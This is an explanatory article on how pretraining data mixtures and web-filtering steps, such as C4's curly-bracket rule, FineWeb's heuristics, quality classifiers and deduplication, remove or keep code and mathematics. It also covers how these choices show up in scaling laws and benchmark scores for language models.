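# How Pretraining Data Mixtures and Filtering Affect the Scaling of Code, Mathematics and Other Skills in Language Models

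## Pretraining corpora, scaling laws and benchmark scores

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position in an enormous body of text. Results improve fairly regularly with larger networks, more text and more computation. Developers therefore fit formulas, called scaling laws, to small training runs and use them to forecast the results of large ones. Scaling laws usually include only the amount of text. But which abilities improve depends heavily on what the text contains. This is clearest for code and mathematics, which make up a small part of the ordinary web.

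The measure of success in pretraining is the loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss at that position is −ln *p*, and its loss on a corpus is the average over all positions. A loss of 2.5 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about one in twelve, as a geometric mean. Models differ in how they split text into tokens, so researchers who compare them often convert the total loss to bits and divide it by the number of bytes in the text, which gives bits per byte.

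Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses the common approximation that a model with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) needs about 6*ND* FLOPs to train on *D* tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs.

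### From web crawl to data mixture

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but most of the archive is discarded before training. A filtering pipeline extracts the text, removes pages that break certain rules, deletes copies and scores the remaining pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail the pipeline behind a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with their data. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about web addresses, length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. One small classifier then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and a second scored their quality, so that the team could draw more heavily on the better pages within each topic.

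Filtering rules are usually chosen with prose in mind, and a rule that suits prose can discard a page of code or formulas. Some of the rules used to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, were written partly to keep code out.

After filtering comes a separate decision about proportions. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, distinguish data selection, which works on single documents, from data mixing, which works on whole sources and sets how much of the training budget each one gets. In their notation a data mixture of *n* sources is a list of weights $k_1, \dots, k_n$, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The model then trains on text drawn from the blend

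$$P_k = k_1 P_1 + k_2 P_2 + \dots + k_n P_n,$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of text in source *i*. Developers can fix the weights for the whole run or change them as training goes on.

The weights need not be proportional to the amount of text available. For OLMo 3, code made up about 1.5% of the tokens that Ettinger and colleagues collected but 6.9% of the tokens they trained on. They collected 137 billion tokens of code and trained on 409 billion, the equivalent of three passes through the code. They also collected 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and trained on 152 billion. General web text fell from 87% of the tokens collected to 76% of those used in training.

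Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, collected the published proportions of four corpora for their experiments. The four were C4 and the corpora used to train OLMo 3, SmolLM3 (a three-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face) and the eight-billion-parameter model from Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, including its mistakes.

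| Share of training tokens (%) | C4 | SmolLM3, stage 1 | OLMo 3, stage 1 | Marin, phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.0 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Mathematics | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| General web text | 100.0 | 79.8 | 76.9 | 92.6 |

The rest is natural language from other sources, such as academic papers and encyclopedias. The 7.1% figure for OLMo 3 matches a smaller sample of the mixture that the Allen Institute released for experiments. The share in the full training run was 6.9%, a difference too small to matter.

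More importantly, the table's figures all describe an opening stage of pretraining, and its categories are loose. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) gives code shares of 12%, 15% and 24% for the three stages of pretraining, so the first figure alone understates how much code the finished model was trained on. Marin kept its opening mixture for 3.8 trillion of an eventual 12.75 trillion tokens, then changed it several times. "Code" in SmolLM3 includes bug discussions and questions from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, which contain a lot of English. Most of the mathematics in OLMo 3 comes from web pages that a classifier picked out of Common Crawl. A web page that counts as general text may well contain a few lines of Python, so 0% means that nobody added a code source, not that the corpus contains no code.

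C4 now serves mainly as a reference corpus. Its simple, well-known composition makes it a convenient baseline. Yamaguchi and colleagues use it as their reference mixture, and Marin tracked loss on a sample of C4 text while training on other data. The data in the other three columns is closer to what developers of open models train on today.

### The standard scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with the formula that most later work starts from:

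$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researcher estimates from the runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calls *E* the irreducible error, which is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text is never wholly predictable. The paper calls *A* and α the parameter prefactor and parameter exponent, and *B* and β the data prefactor and data exponent. *A* and α determine the penalty for a network of finite size, and *B* and β determine the penalty for a finite amount of training text. A larger β means that the data penalty shrinks faster as the number of tokens grows.

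An example needs values for the constants, and the best-known ones are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the original fit did not describe them well. Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting errors over data points instead of summing them, which made their optimiser stop too early. Rounding the data exponent in the printed paper made the fit worse. In the corrected fit, *E* = 1.8172, the parameter penalty has prefactor *A* = 482.01 and exponent α = 0.3478, and the data penalty has prefactor *B* = 2085.43 and exponent β = 0.3658.

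The earlier example, a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, has roughly the ratio of tokens to parameters that makes best use of a fixed compute budget under this law. Its parameter penalty is 0.357 and its data penalty is 0.356, so the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. Doubling the tokens multiplies the data penalty by $2^{-0.3658}$, or 0.776, and lowers the predicted loss to 2.450. Ten times the original tokens would lower it to 2.328. More data doesn't reduce the parameter penalty, so the predicted loss for this model can't fall below 1.817 + 0.357 = 2.174.

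The original constants, unrounded, give almost the same answer for the same model on 20 billion tokens, 2.531, but for unlimited text they give 2.053 instead of 2.174. Fits that agree within the range of the data often disagree beyond it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the usual fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute, the equally good fits disagreed by factors of between 14 and 146 about the compute needed to reach a given loss. Long extrapolations are therefore unreliable even when the training data stay the same.

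*D* counts training tokens regardless of their content, so with the same constants the formula gives the same loss for twenty billion tokens of C4 as for twenty billion tokens of the OLMo 3 mixture. Any effect of the content must therefore come through the five constants, and constants fitted on one corpus may not hold for another. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues describe *E* as the loss of an ideal model of the data distribution. Source code and newspaper prose are not equally predictable, so they cannot be expected to have the same *E*. The same team repeated part of their analysis on C4 and on GitHub code, and again found that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. This supports their rule for dividing a compute budget, but it doesn't show what the resulting model can do.

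*L* has a related weakness. Hoffmann's team measured it on the training text, where the overall loss is an average of the losses on each part of the mixture, weighted by share of tokens. Suppose that code is 7% of a mixture and the loss on code falls by 0.5, a large improvement. This lowers the overall loss by only 0.035, less than half the reduction that the one-billion-parameter model above got from doubling its tokens. If a corpus contains no code, the loss on code has no weight, and the training loss can keep falling smoothly whether or not the model is learning anything about programs.

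### Benchmarks and chance level

Researchers measure particular skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Six benchmarks recur throughout the literature on pretraining data. The table shows the scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the two sizes of OLMo 3 as base models, before the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

| Benchmark | Task | Chance level | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
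|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible of four endings to a short everyday scene | 25% | 77.7% | 84.8% |
| ARC | Answer a school science question, usually with four options | about 25% | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| GSM8K | Solve a grade-school word problem and write out the answer | about 0% | 75.5% | 80.6% |
| MATH | Solve a competition problem and write out the answer | about 0% | 40.0% | 43.8% |
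| HumanEval | Complete a Python function from a description of it | about 0% | 49.1% | 65.8% |
| MBPP | Write a short Python program from a brief request | about 0% | 43.6% | 59.6% |

These base models had also gone through a shorter second training stage of 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics and coding problems, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the 7% code share.

The first two benchmarks are multiple choice. Even a small base model that cannot hold a conversation can be scored on them, because the scorer only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, often after adjusting for their length. On GSM8K and MATH, the model writes out a solution and the scorer checks the final answer. On HumanEval and MBPP, the scorer runs the model's program against a set of tests. Results on these two are usually reported as pass@1, the share of problems the model solves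 in a single attempt.

Chance level is the score to expect from a model without the skill, and it differs sharply between these formats. Blind guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Blind guessing almost never produces the right number in a word problem or a working program. So 25% on HellaSwag and 0% on GSM8K amount to the same result, and a chart that shows them side by side can mislead. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, put multiple-choice scores on a common footing with the formula

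$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

where *Q* is the raw accuracy and $Q_{\text{random}}$ the chance level. A raw score of 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%. They did not take 25% for granted but estimated the chance level of each test from ten very small models, each trained with less than $10^{17}$ FLOPs. Chance level matters a good deal in their work, since the models they trained on C4 alone scored at random on code and mathematics.

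None of the six benchmarks is still very informative about the best models. Leading models of 2026 have largely saturated GSM8K and HumanEval, and open models of moderate size were close to the ceiling a year earlier. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a version of OLMo 3 trained further in step-by-step reasoning, scored 96.2% on MATH, which is much harder than GSM8K, and 91.5% on HumanEvalPlus, a stricter version of HumanEval. Ettinger and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model of the same size, scored 95.4% on MATH and 91.2% on HumanEvalPlus.

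The old tests remain useful for experiments on pretraining data, which use small base models because training a frontier model twenty times to compare twenty corpora would be too expensive. The largest data experiments for OLMo 3 used models with one billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. For models this small, the tests are often too hard rather than too easy, with scores at chance on mathematics, code and even multiple choice. Ettinger and colleagues therefore evaluated their small models by bits per byte on the correct answers, which can show improvement well before a model gets a single problem right.

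## How web filters remove code and mathematics

*Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) estimates that mathematical content makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl. That could still be a very large number of pages, because the archive holds more than 300 billion documents. Code is scattered through tutorials, software documentation and forum answers. Filtering pipelines lose much of both the mathematics and the code. Some of the loss is deliberate. C4, for example, has a rule against code. The rest is accidental, as when a rule meant to remove menus also matches a line of Python, or a program that converts HTML to text drops the equations.

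Two invented pages make the steps easier to follow. One is a programming tutorial:

```
Adding tax to a price
A function lets you reuse a calculation. This one adds 20% tax to a price.
def add_tax(price):
    return price * 1.2
The first line names the function and its input. The second line sends back the answer.
To use it, write add_tax(50). The result is 60.
JavaScript has a similar syntax, with curly brackets around the body.
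```

The other is a worked algebra solution:

```
Solve 3x + 5 = 20.
Subtract 5 from both sides.
3x = 15
Divide both sides by 3.
x = 5
Check the answer by putting it back into the equation.
3(5) + 5 = 20
Both sides are equal, so the solution is correct.
```

Many pipelines would drop pages this short for their length alone, so these examples represent longer pages with the same proportions of prose, code and equations.

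### Text extraction

A crawled page arrives as HTML, which mixes the text with menus, advertisements and formatting instructions. Common Crawl offers its own plain-text version, and C4 starts from that. Most later pipelines go back to the HTML and run an extractor, a program meant to keep the main text and discard the rest. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three popular ones. jusText cuts a page into blocks and chooses which to keep based on their length, links and share of very common words such as "the" and "of". Code contains few such words, so jusText often discards code blocks. Trafilatura and Resiliparse keep some of them, but Trafilatura tends to run lines together and strip the indentation. Indentation is part of Python's syntax, so a function containing a loop no longer works without it.

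Equations pose a different problem because websites have no standard way of writing them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues list MathML, images and two display programs, MathJax and KaTeX, among the common methods. Common Crawl often lacks the scripts and style sheets that a browser would use to draw the equations, so an extractor has to recognise the raw notation. The equations on the algebra page above survive this stage because they are ordinary characters. If the site had used images, only the words would remain.

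Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, measured the damage on 545 web pages rich in code, formulas and tables. Human annotators had written out the correct text of each page. The score for an extracted code block or formula is

$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

where the edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the extracted version into the correct one. A perfect copy scores 1.

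| Extractor | Code blocks | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Resiliparse | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The team built both the test and one of the extractors, MinerU-HTML, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The very low scores for code probably overstate the loss, because Resiliparse often drops the markers that show where a code block begins and ends. This makes the code hard to tell from the surrounding text even when its characters are still there. Li, Gardner and colleagues looked at the extracted text directly and thought Resiliparse preserved the layout of code better than Trafilatura did.

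They also tested whether the choice of extractor affects how well a model codes. They selected web pages with real code blocks, ran each extractor on them and used the extracted text as a quarter of the training mixture. Another quarter was ordinary source code, and the rest was general web text. One set of models, with seven billion parameters, trained from scratch on 276 billion tokens. Another set started from a model that had trained on two trillion tokens and continued for 200 billion more. The scores are pass@1 on HumanEval, averaged over five programming languages.

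| Extractor for the pages with code | Continued training | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 25.0% | 18.1% |
| Trafilatura | 24.0% | 18.6% |
| jusText | 21.4% | 16.1% |
| None (general web text instead) | 22.5% | 18.9% |

Pages processed with jusText were worse training data for coding than general web text, presumably because the code they discussed had been removed. The other differences are small, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure how much scores vary by chance. Because every model also had a large supply of intact source code, the experiment provides little evidence about a corpus like C4, in which web pages are the only source of code. Some teams avoid losing this content by returning to the HTML and building separate corpora of mathematics or code.

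### Language identification and C4's rules

The next step discards pages that aren't in English. C4 keeps a page only if a language detector gives it at least a 99% probability of being English, while FineWeb, a web corpus that Hugging Face released in 2024, requires 65%. Detectors score the page as a whole, so an English tutorial with a few lines of code should pass easily. A page that is nearly all code or symbols contains little English and may fail, especially at 99%.

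Then come rules about lines and pages. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built C4 to train a model for tasks such as translation, summarisation and answering questions about a passage. They listed source code, along with offensive language and placeholder text, as content unlikely to help with any of these. Including the language test, C4 has nine rules:

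- Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
- Keep only lines with at least three words.
- Discard pages with fewer than five sentences.
- Discard pages that contain any word on a public list of obscene words.
- Remove lines that contain the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a warning to switch it on.
- Discard pages that contain "lorem ipsum", the usual placeholder text.
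- Discard pages that contain a curly bracket, because many programming languages use it and ordinary prose does not.
- Where a passage of three sentences occurs more than once in the corpus, keep one copy.
- Discard pages that fall short of the 99% threshold for English.

Only the curly-bracket rule is aimed at code, but it isn't the only one that removes it. The punctuation rule deletes both lines of the Python function, which end in a colon and a digit, as well as the tutorial's title. The JavaScript rule deletes the last line, although that line is a remark about syntax and not a warning. This is left:

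> A function lets you reuse a calculation. This one adds 20% tax to a price. The first line names the function and its input. The second line sends back the answer. To use it, write add_tax(50). The result is 60.

The page stays in the corpus because it has six sentences, but the two lines of code it explains are gone. If the tutorial had been about JavaScript, the filter would have removed the whole page, because the function would have needed curly brackets.

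The algebra solution loses the three lines that contain only an equation:

> Solve 3x + 5 = 20. Subtract 5 from both sides. Divide both sides by 3. Check the answer by putting it back into the equation. Both sides are equal, so the solution is correct.

It has exactly five sentences, just enough to be kept, but it loses the intermediate step and the answer. A more advanced page could easily be removed entirely. LaTeX, the standard notation for typing mathematics, uses curly brackets to group symbols, so the fraction 15/3 is written `\frac{15}{3}`. Raffel and colleagues intended their curly-bracket rule for code, but it also removes any page containing such a fraction.

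The public script for building C4 is less strict than the published description because it checks for curly brackets only in lines that have passed the punctuation rule. The line `function addTax(price) {` ends in a bracket, so it fails the punctuation rule and the script deletes only that line. A sentence that contains a LaTeX fraction and ends in a full stop passes the punctuation rule but fails the bracket test, so the script discards the whole page. The bracket rule was meant to remove code, but it may have discarded pages with mathematics more often than pages with JavaScript.

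Some code also gets through. The line `greeting = "hello"` ends in a quotation mark and counts as three words, so it passes. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) used C4 as the code-free part of their training mixtures, but they think a small amount of code likely remains in it.

### FineWeb's tests of the rules

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, measured how much text C4's rules remove. While building FineWeb, they noticed that models trained on C4 still scored higher on HellaSwag, even though C4 was older and much smaller. To find out why, they applied the rules, separately and in combination, to the 2019 crawl that C4 came from, and trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on about 28 billion tokens of each version.

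| Rule | Tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | about 30% | largest gain from a single rule |
| Word length | 4.3% | small gain |
| Curly bracket | 2.8% | small gain |
| "Lorem ipsum", JavaScript and policy notices | under 0.5% each | no separate test |
| All except final punctuation | about 7% | larger gain than final punctuation alone |

Applying all the rules together matched C4's score. The 2.8% for curly brackets doesn't measure how much code the crawl contained, because some of the removed pages would have been mostly prose and plenty of Python code has none.

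Penedo and colleagues adopted every rule in the table except the one on final punctuation, which they thought removed too much. To find milder replacements, they computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl, picked 16 thresholds that separated the two, and kept the three that raised benchmark scores most. FineWeb drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

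The invented tutorial passes FineWeb's filters with its Python function intact, because four of its seven lines end in punctuation and only three are short. A JavaScript version would still fail because of its curly brackets. FineWeb would discard the whole algebra page, part of which C4 kept, because six of its eight lines (75%) are shorter than 30 characters. Short lines are typical of menus and lists of links, but people also use them to set out calculations.

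The benchmark scores would not have shown any of this. Penedo and colleagues used eight multiple-choice benchmarks, none of which requires a model to write a program or work out a solution. They reasonably wanted tests on which small models scored above chance, improved steadily during training and gave similar results from run to run. Models this small usually don't score above chance on tests of code and mathematics, but leaving those tests out biases the choice of filter. Each model trained on the same number of tokens, so whenever a rule deleted code, other text took its place. If the benchmarks test only everyday prose, that exchange will tend to look like an improvement, or at worst make no difference. The small gain from the curly-bracket rule means only that the deleted pages were less useful for HellaSwag than the pages that replaced them, not that they were bad training data. Measuring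 bits per byte on code, as Ettinger and colleagues did for OLMo 3, might have shown that the filters made even models this small worse at code.

Ma and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text from their own extractor and from Trafilatura, filtering both sets of text in the same way. Average accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 50.8% with their extractor and 49.7% with Trafilatura. Again, none of the benchmarks required writing a program or a worked solution, so the comparison doesn't measure the skills that intact code and formulas should help most.

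### Quality classifiers

Many recent pipelines add a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by its resemblance to chosen examples. One of the most influential comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM) by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024). They fixed the training recipe and varied only the data, so that differences in model performance would come from the choice of pages. Of the seven filtering methods they tried, fastText performed best. It is a simple, fast classifier that uses the words on a page and pairs of neighbouring words.

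The classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half negative. The negatives were a random sample of RefinedWeb, a web corpus already filtered with rules. For the positives, the team compared several sources, including Wikipedia and OpenWebText2. The best results came from a less conventional combination of OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The scores below come from models with about seven billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. CORE is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 is chance level, and the last column is the same kind of average over all 53 tasks.

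| Positive examples | Share of pages kept | CORE | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 21.4 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 21.5 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 20.3 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 18.7 |

Li, Fang and colleagues chose the version in the first row and kept the top 10% of pages. That threshold is clearly better on CORE, a set of tasks that give steady results in small models, such as HellaSwag and the easier part of ARC. On the full set of tasks, which includes some coding, keeping the top 15% works just as well.

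The classifier's effect on technical pages is less certain, because these scores describe a whole corpus and can't show whether the classifier ranks a page of Python above or below an equally good page of prose. The team reports that its models are weaker at code and mathematics than at language understanding, and attributes this to its own focus on language. For its largest run, it added a source code corpus and a mathematics corpus, which brought the total from 3.8 to 4.1 trillion tokens.

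In another experiment, the team replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, StackExchange and GitHub code. The CORE score rose by 2.2 points when the web text was C4, but fell by 1.6 when it was an early version of the DCLM corpus. This suggests that adding other sources helps less on language tasks when the web text is well filtered. It provides little evidence about whether a model needs GitHub to learn programming, because CORE mainly tests language and general knowledge.

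A strict classifier can also improve how well a model predicts code. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, about 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues trained that classifier on ratings by a large language model, which they asked to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. Even so, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted programming text better than the one trained on FineWeb, probably because the classifier keeps tutorials and removes most shopping pages.

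### Deduplication

Pipelines differ on when to remove duplicates, and FineWeb does it before applying C4's rules. Its method, MinHash, compares pages by the five-word sequences they contain. The program computes 112 short fingerprints of each page, arranges them in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. If the pages share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the probability of this is

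$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

which is about 77% for *s* = 0.75 and 5% for *s* = 0.5. One page from each set of duplicates stays in the corpus.

Code blocks and equations on copied pages therefore appear less often, but they are not lost, as they can be at the earlier steps. This probably affects documentation and popular forum answers, which other sites often copy. Worked solutions produced from a template may also be removed if they share most of their wording.

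Removing more duplicates can make a dataset worse. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, the oldest crawls lost up to 90% of their text. For one crawl from 2013, they trained one model on the remaining tenth and another on the removed text, which they had deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. They therefore built FineWeb by removing duplicates only within each crawl.

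### Recovering useful pages from low-rated web data

A classifier that gives each page a single score ranks news reports and programming tutorials on the same scale. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) examined what useful text is lost as a result. The team works at Amazon, which has a web corpus sorted into 200 quality levels by a combination of three classifiers. Text in level 200 would normally be used for training. The team searched for useful pages in levels 191 to 199, and then in levels 150 to 190, which many pipelines would discard.

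One research team gave each page separate labels instead of a new overall score. The labels describe the educational level the page assumes, the depth of its reasoning, the type of knowledge it contains, such as procedural knowledge (how to do something), and how quickly it goes out of date. The team used a large language model to label 14 million pages and trained smaller models to reproduce its labels. It then trained models on pages with one label at a time, using 42.8 billion tokens per run. Procedural knowledge, deeper reasoning and content that doesn't go out of date all improved performance in mathematics and code. Pages with no reasoning hurt performance, as did pages that the extractor or crawler had cut short.

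The team built 12 combined filters from the five best labels. The best filter overall keeps pages that assume more knowledge than a general audience has, involve at least intermediate reasoning and do not go out of date. It does not use the procedural knowledge label, although that label is useful on its own. Only 10.3% of the text in levels 191 to 199 passes the filter. The table compares models trained on the filtered pages with a model trained on unfiltered level 200, at 56.6 billion tokens. The values are losses on the correct answers, so lower is better. Minerva-Math is a version of the MATH benchmark.

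| Benchmark | Levels 191–199, filtered | Levels 150–190, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.5% lower | about 18% higher |
| Minerva-Math | 10.9% lower | about 14% higher |
| HumanEval | 13.7% lower | 12.3% lower |
| MBPP | 13.7% lower | 11.1% lower |

For code, selected pages from far down the ranking were better training data than the top level. For mathematics, only selected pages from just below the top were better, although training on the lower group's selected pages still gave a Minerva-Math loss 26.5% lower than training on the same levels unfiltered. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering dozens of school and university subjects, the selected pages from levels 191 to 199 did slightly worse than level 200, with a loss about 4% higher.

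These are improvements in loss, not in the number of problems solved. The corpus is also private, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment. A filter that keeps a tenth of the text leaves much less to train on, which matters more in a run of several trillion tokens than in one of 57 billion.

The filter may work largely by changing the kinds of page in the corpus. Among pages in levels 191 to 199 that do not go out of date, tutorials make up 19.6% of the text, question-and-answer forums 16.6% and documentation 6.5%. Among the most time-sensitive pages, news articles make up 85.4% of the text and tutorials round to zero. Code on the web usually appears in tutorials, forums and documentation, so the filtered corpus probably has more code per token. Varshney and colleagues used only web pages, and the coding gains suggest that their data still contained a good deal of code, much of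 it on pages with low ratings.

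## Training the same models on C4 and on a mixture with code and mathematics

Training the same models on different corpora directly tests whether losing code and mathematics matters. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained many models on a mixture rich in code and mathematics, and found that benchmark accuracy rose with compute along a simple curve. To check whether the curve depended on the mixture, they trained some of the models again on C4.

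### Two sets of training runs

The main mixture was 75% web text from the DCLM corpus, 15% source code from The Stack v2 (a collection of public code repositories) and 10% OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of mathematics problems with worked solutions. Code and mathematics made up a quarter of the training tokens, compared with about a tenth in the first stage of OLMo 3. The models had between 40 million and 17.6 billion parameters, and most trained on 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. The largest run used 357 billion tokens and $3.77 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs.

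The C4 runs used the same architecture and training settings, with the ratio fixed at 20 tokens per parameter. They covered 44 compute budgets between $10^{18}$ and $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. The smallest model had 90 million parameters and was trained on 1.8 billion tokens, and the largest had 7.05 billion parameters and was trained on 136.9 billion tokens.

Every C4 model has a counterpart of the same size that trained on the same number of tokens from the mixture. This comparison is much cleaner than one between two published models, which usually also differ in architecture, training settings and total data. The largest C4 model trained on 136.9 billion tokens, all from web pages. Its counterpart trained on about 103 billion tokens of web text, 20.5 billion of source code and 13.7 billion of mathematics problems.

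Nine of the team's twelve benchmarks test general knowledge, language and common sense. The other three are GSM8K, HumanEval and LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems, a harder set of programming tasks).

### A law that predicts accuracy directly

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts loss, but developers usually want to know about accuracy. One common approach takes two stages, with one curve from compute to loss and a second from loss to accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues left out the loss and fitted a single curve for each benchmark:

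$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*C* is the training compute in FLOPs and *Q* is the accuracy after the correction for chance, so 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. *A* and α are constants fitted to the benchmark, and have nothing to do with the *A* and α in the law for loss. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and *Q* approaches 1. Taking logarithms again gives

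$$\ln(-\ln Q) = \ln A - \alpha \ln C,$$

which is a straight line when plotted against ln *C*. Two points are enough to draw it.

As an invented example, suppose a model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOPs has a corrected accuracy of 0.10, and one trained with $10^{21}$ FLOPs has 0.30. Then −ln *Q* is 2.303 for the smaller model and 1.204 for the larger, so using ten times the compute multiplies −ln *Q* by 0.523. Under the law, the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.523 again. At $10^{22}$ FLOPs, −ln *Q* should be 1.204 × 0.523 = 0.630, which gives a corrected accuracy of $e^{-0.630}$, or about 0.53. On a four-option test, the three raw scores would be 32.5%, 47.5% and 65%.

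The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It is steepest where *Q* = 1/*e*, about 37%, so accuracy gains seem to speed up below that point and slow down above it, even though the constants stay the same.

The law cannot fit a score of zero, because −ln *Q* grows without limit as *Q* falls towards 0, and no finite value of *A* can match it. A score slightly below chance, which is common on multiple-choice tests when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, makes *Q* negative, so it has no real logarithm. Scores just above chance are unreliable. HumanEval has 164 problems, and with one attempt at each, a model that solves one problem has −ln *Q* = 5.1, while a model that solves two has 4.4. One lucky program can therefore move a point a long way, and a line fitted through such points would mostly reflect chance variation. To avoid these problems, Krajewski and colleagues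 fitted the law only to scores more than five percentage points above chance. They lowered the margin to two points for LBPP because all their models did poorly on it.

The researchers tested the law on the mixture by fitting it to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and predicting the scores of larger runs. The average relative error was 2.0%, compared with 2.7% for a more flexible curve that can bend. Two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%, probably because errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted accuracy. Another set of fits allowed for a ceiling below 100%, because some benchmark questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers. In those fits, the error ranged from 0.3% on PIQA, a test of practical common sense, to 11%, or about six percentage points, on GSM8K. Mathematics was the hardest skill to predict, even for models that had trained on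 a lot of it.

### Results on C4

The models trained on C4 scored at chance level on code and mathematics. On eight of the other benchmarks, accuracy rose more than ten points above chance, and the law fitted all eight well.

How much this tells us depends on how the counterparts did. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version of the law with separate terms for parameters and training tokens:

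$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The table gives estimated scores for the 7.05-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture, the counterpart of the largest C4 model. The estimates come from the fitted curve and its published constants, so the measured scores will differ a little.

| Benchmark | Task | Chance level | Estimated score on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Answer an easier school science question | 29% | 73% |
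| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder school science question | 22% | 47% |
| SciQ | Answer a science exam question | 30% | 92% |
| PIQA | Choose the better way to do a practical task | 53% | 79% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible ending | 25% | 77% |
| WinoGrande | Work out which of two things a sentence refers to | 50% | 69% |
| WebQuestions | Answer a factual question in a few words | 0% | 19% |
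| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question in a few words | 0% | 35% |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 0% | 72% |
| GSM8K | Solve a grade-school word problem | 0% | 38% |
| HumanEval | Complete a Python function | 0% | 30% |
| LBPP | Write a harder Python program | 0% | 7% |

The gap on GSM8K and HumanEval is far too large to be noise. LBPP adds little to the comparison of the two corpora because even the better-prepared model solves only one in fourteen of its problems.

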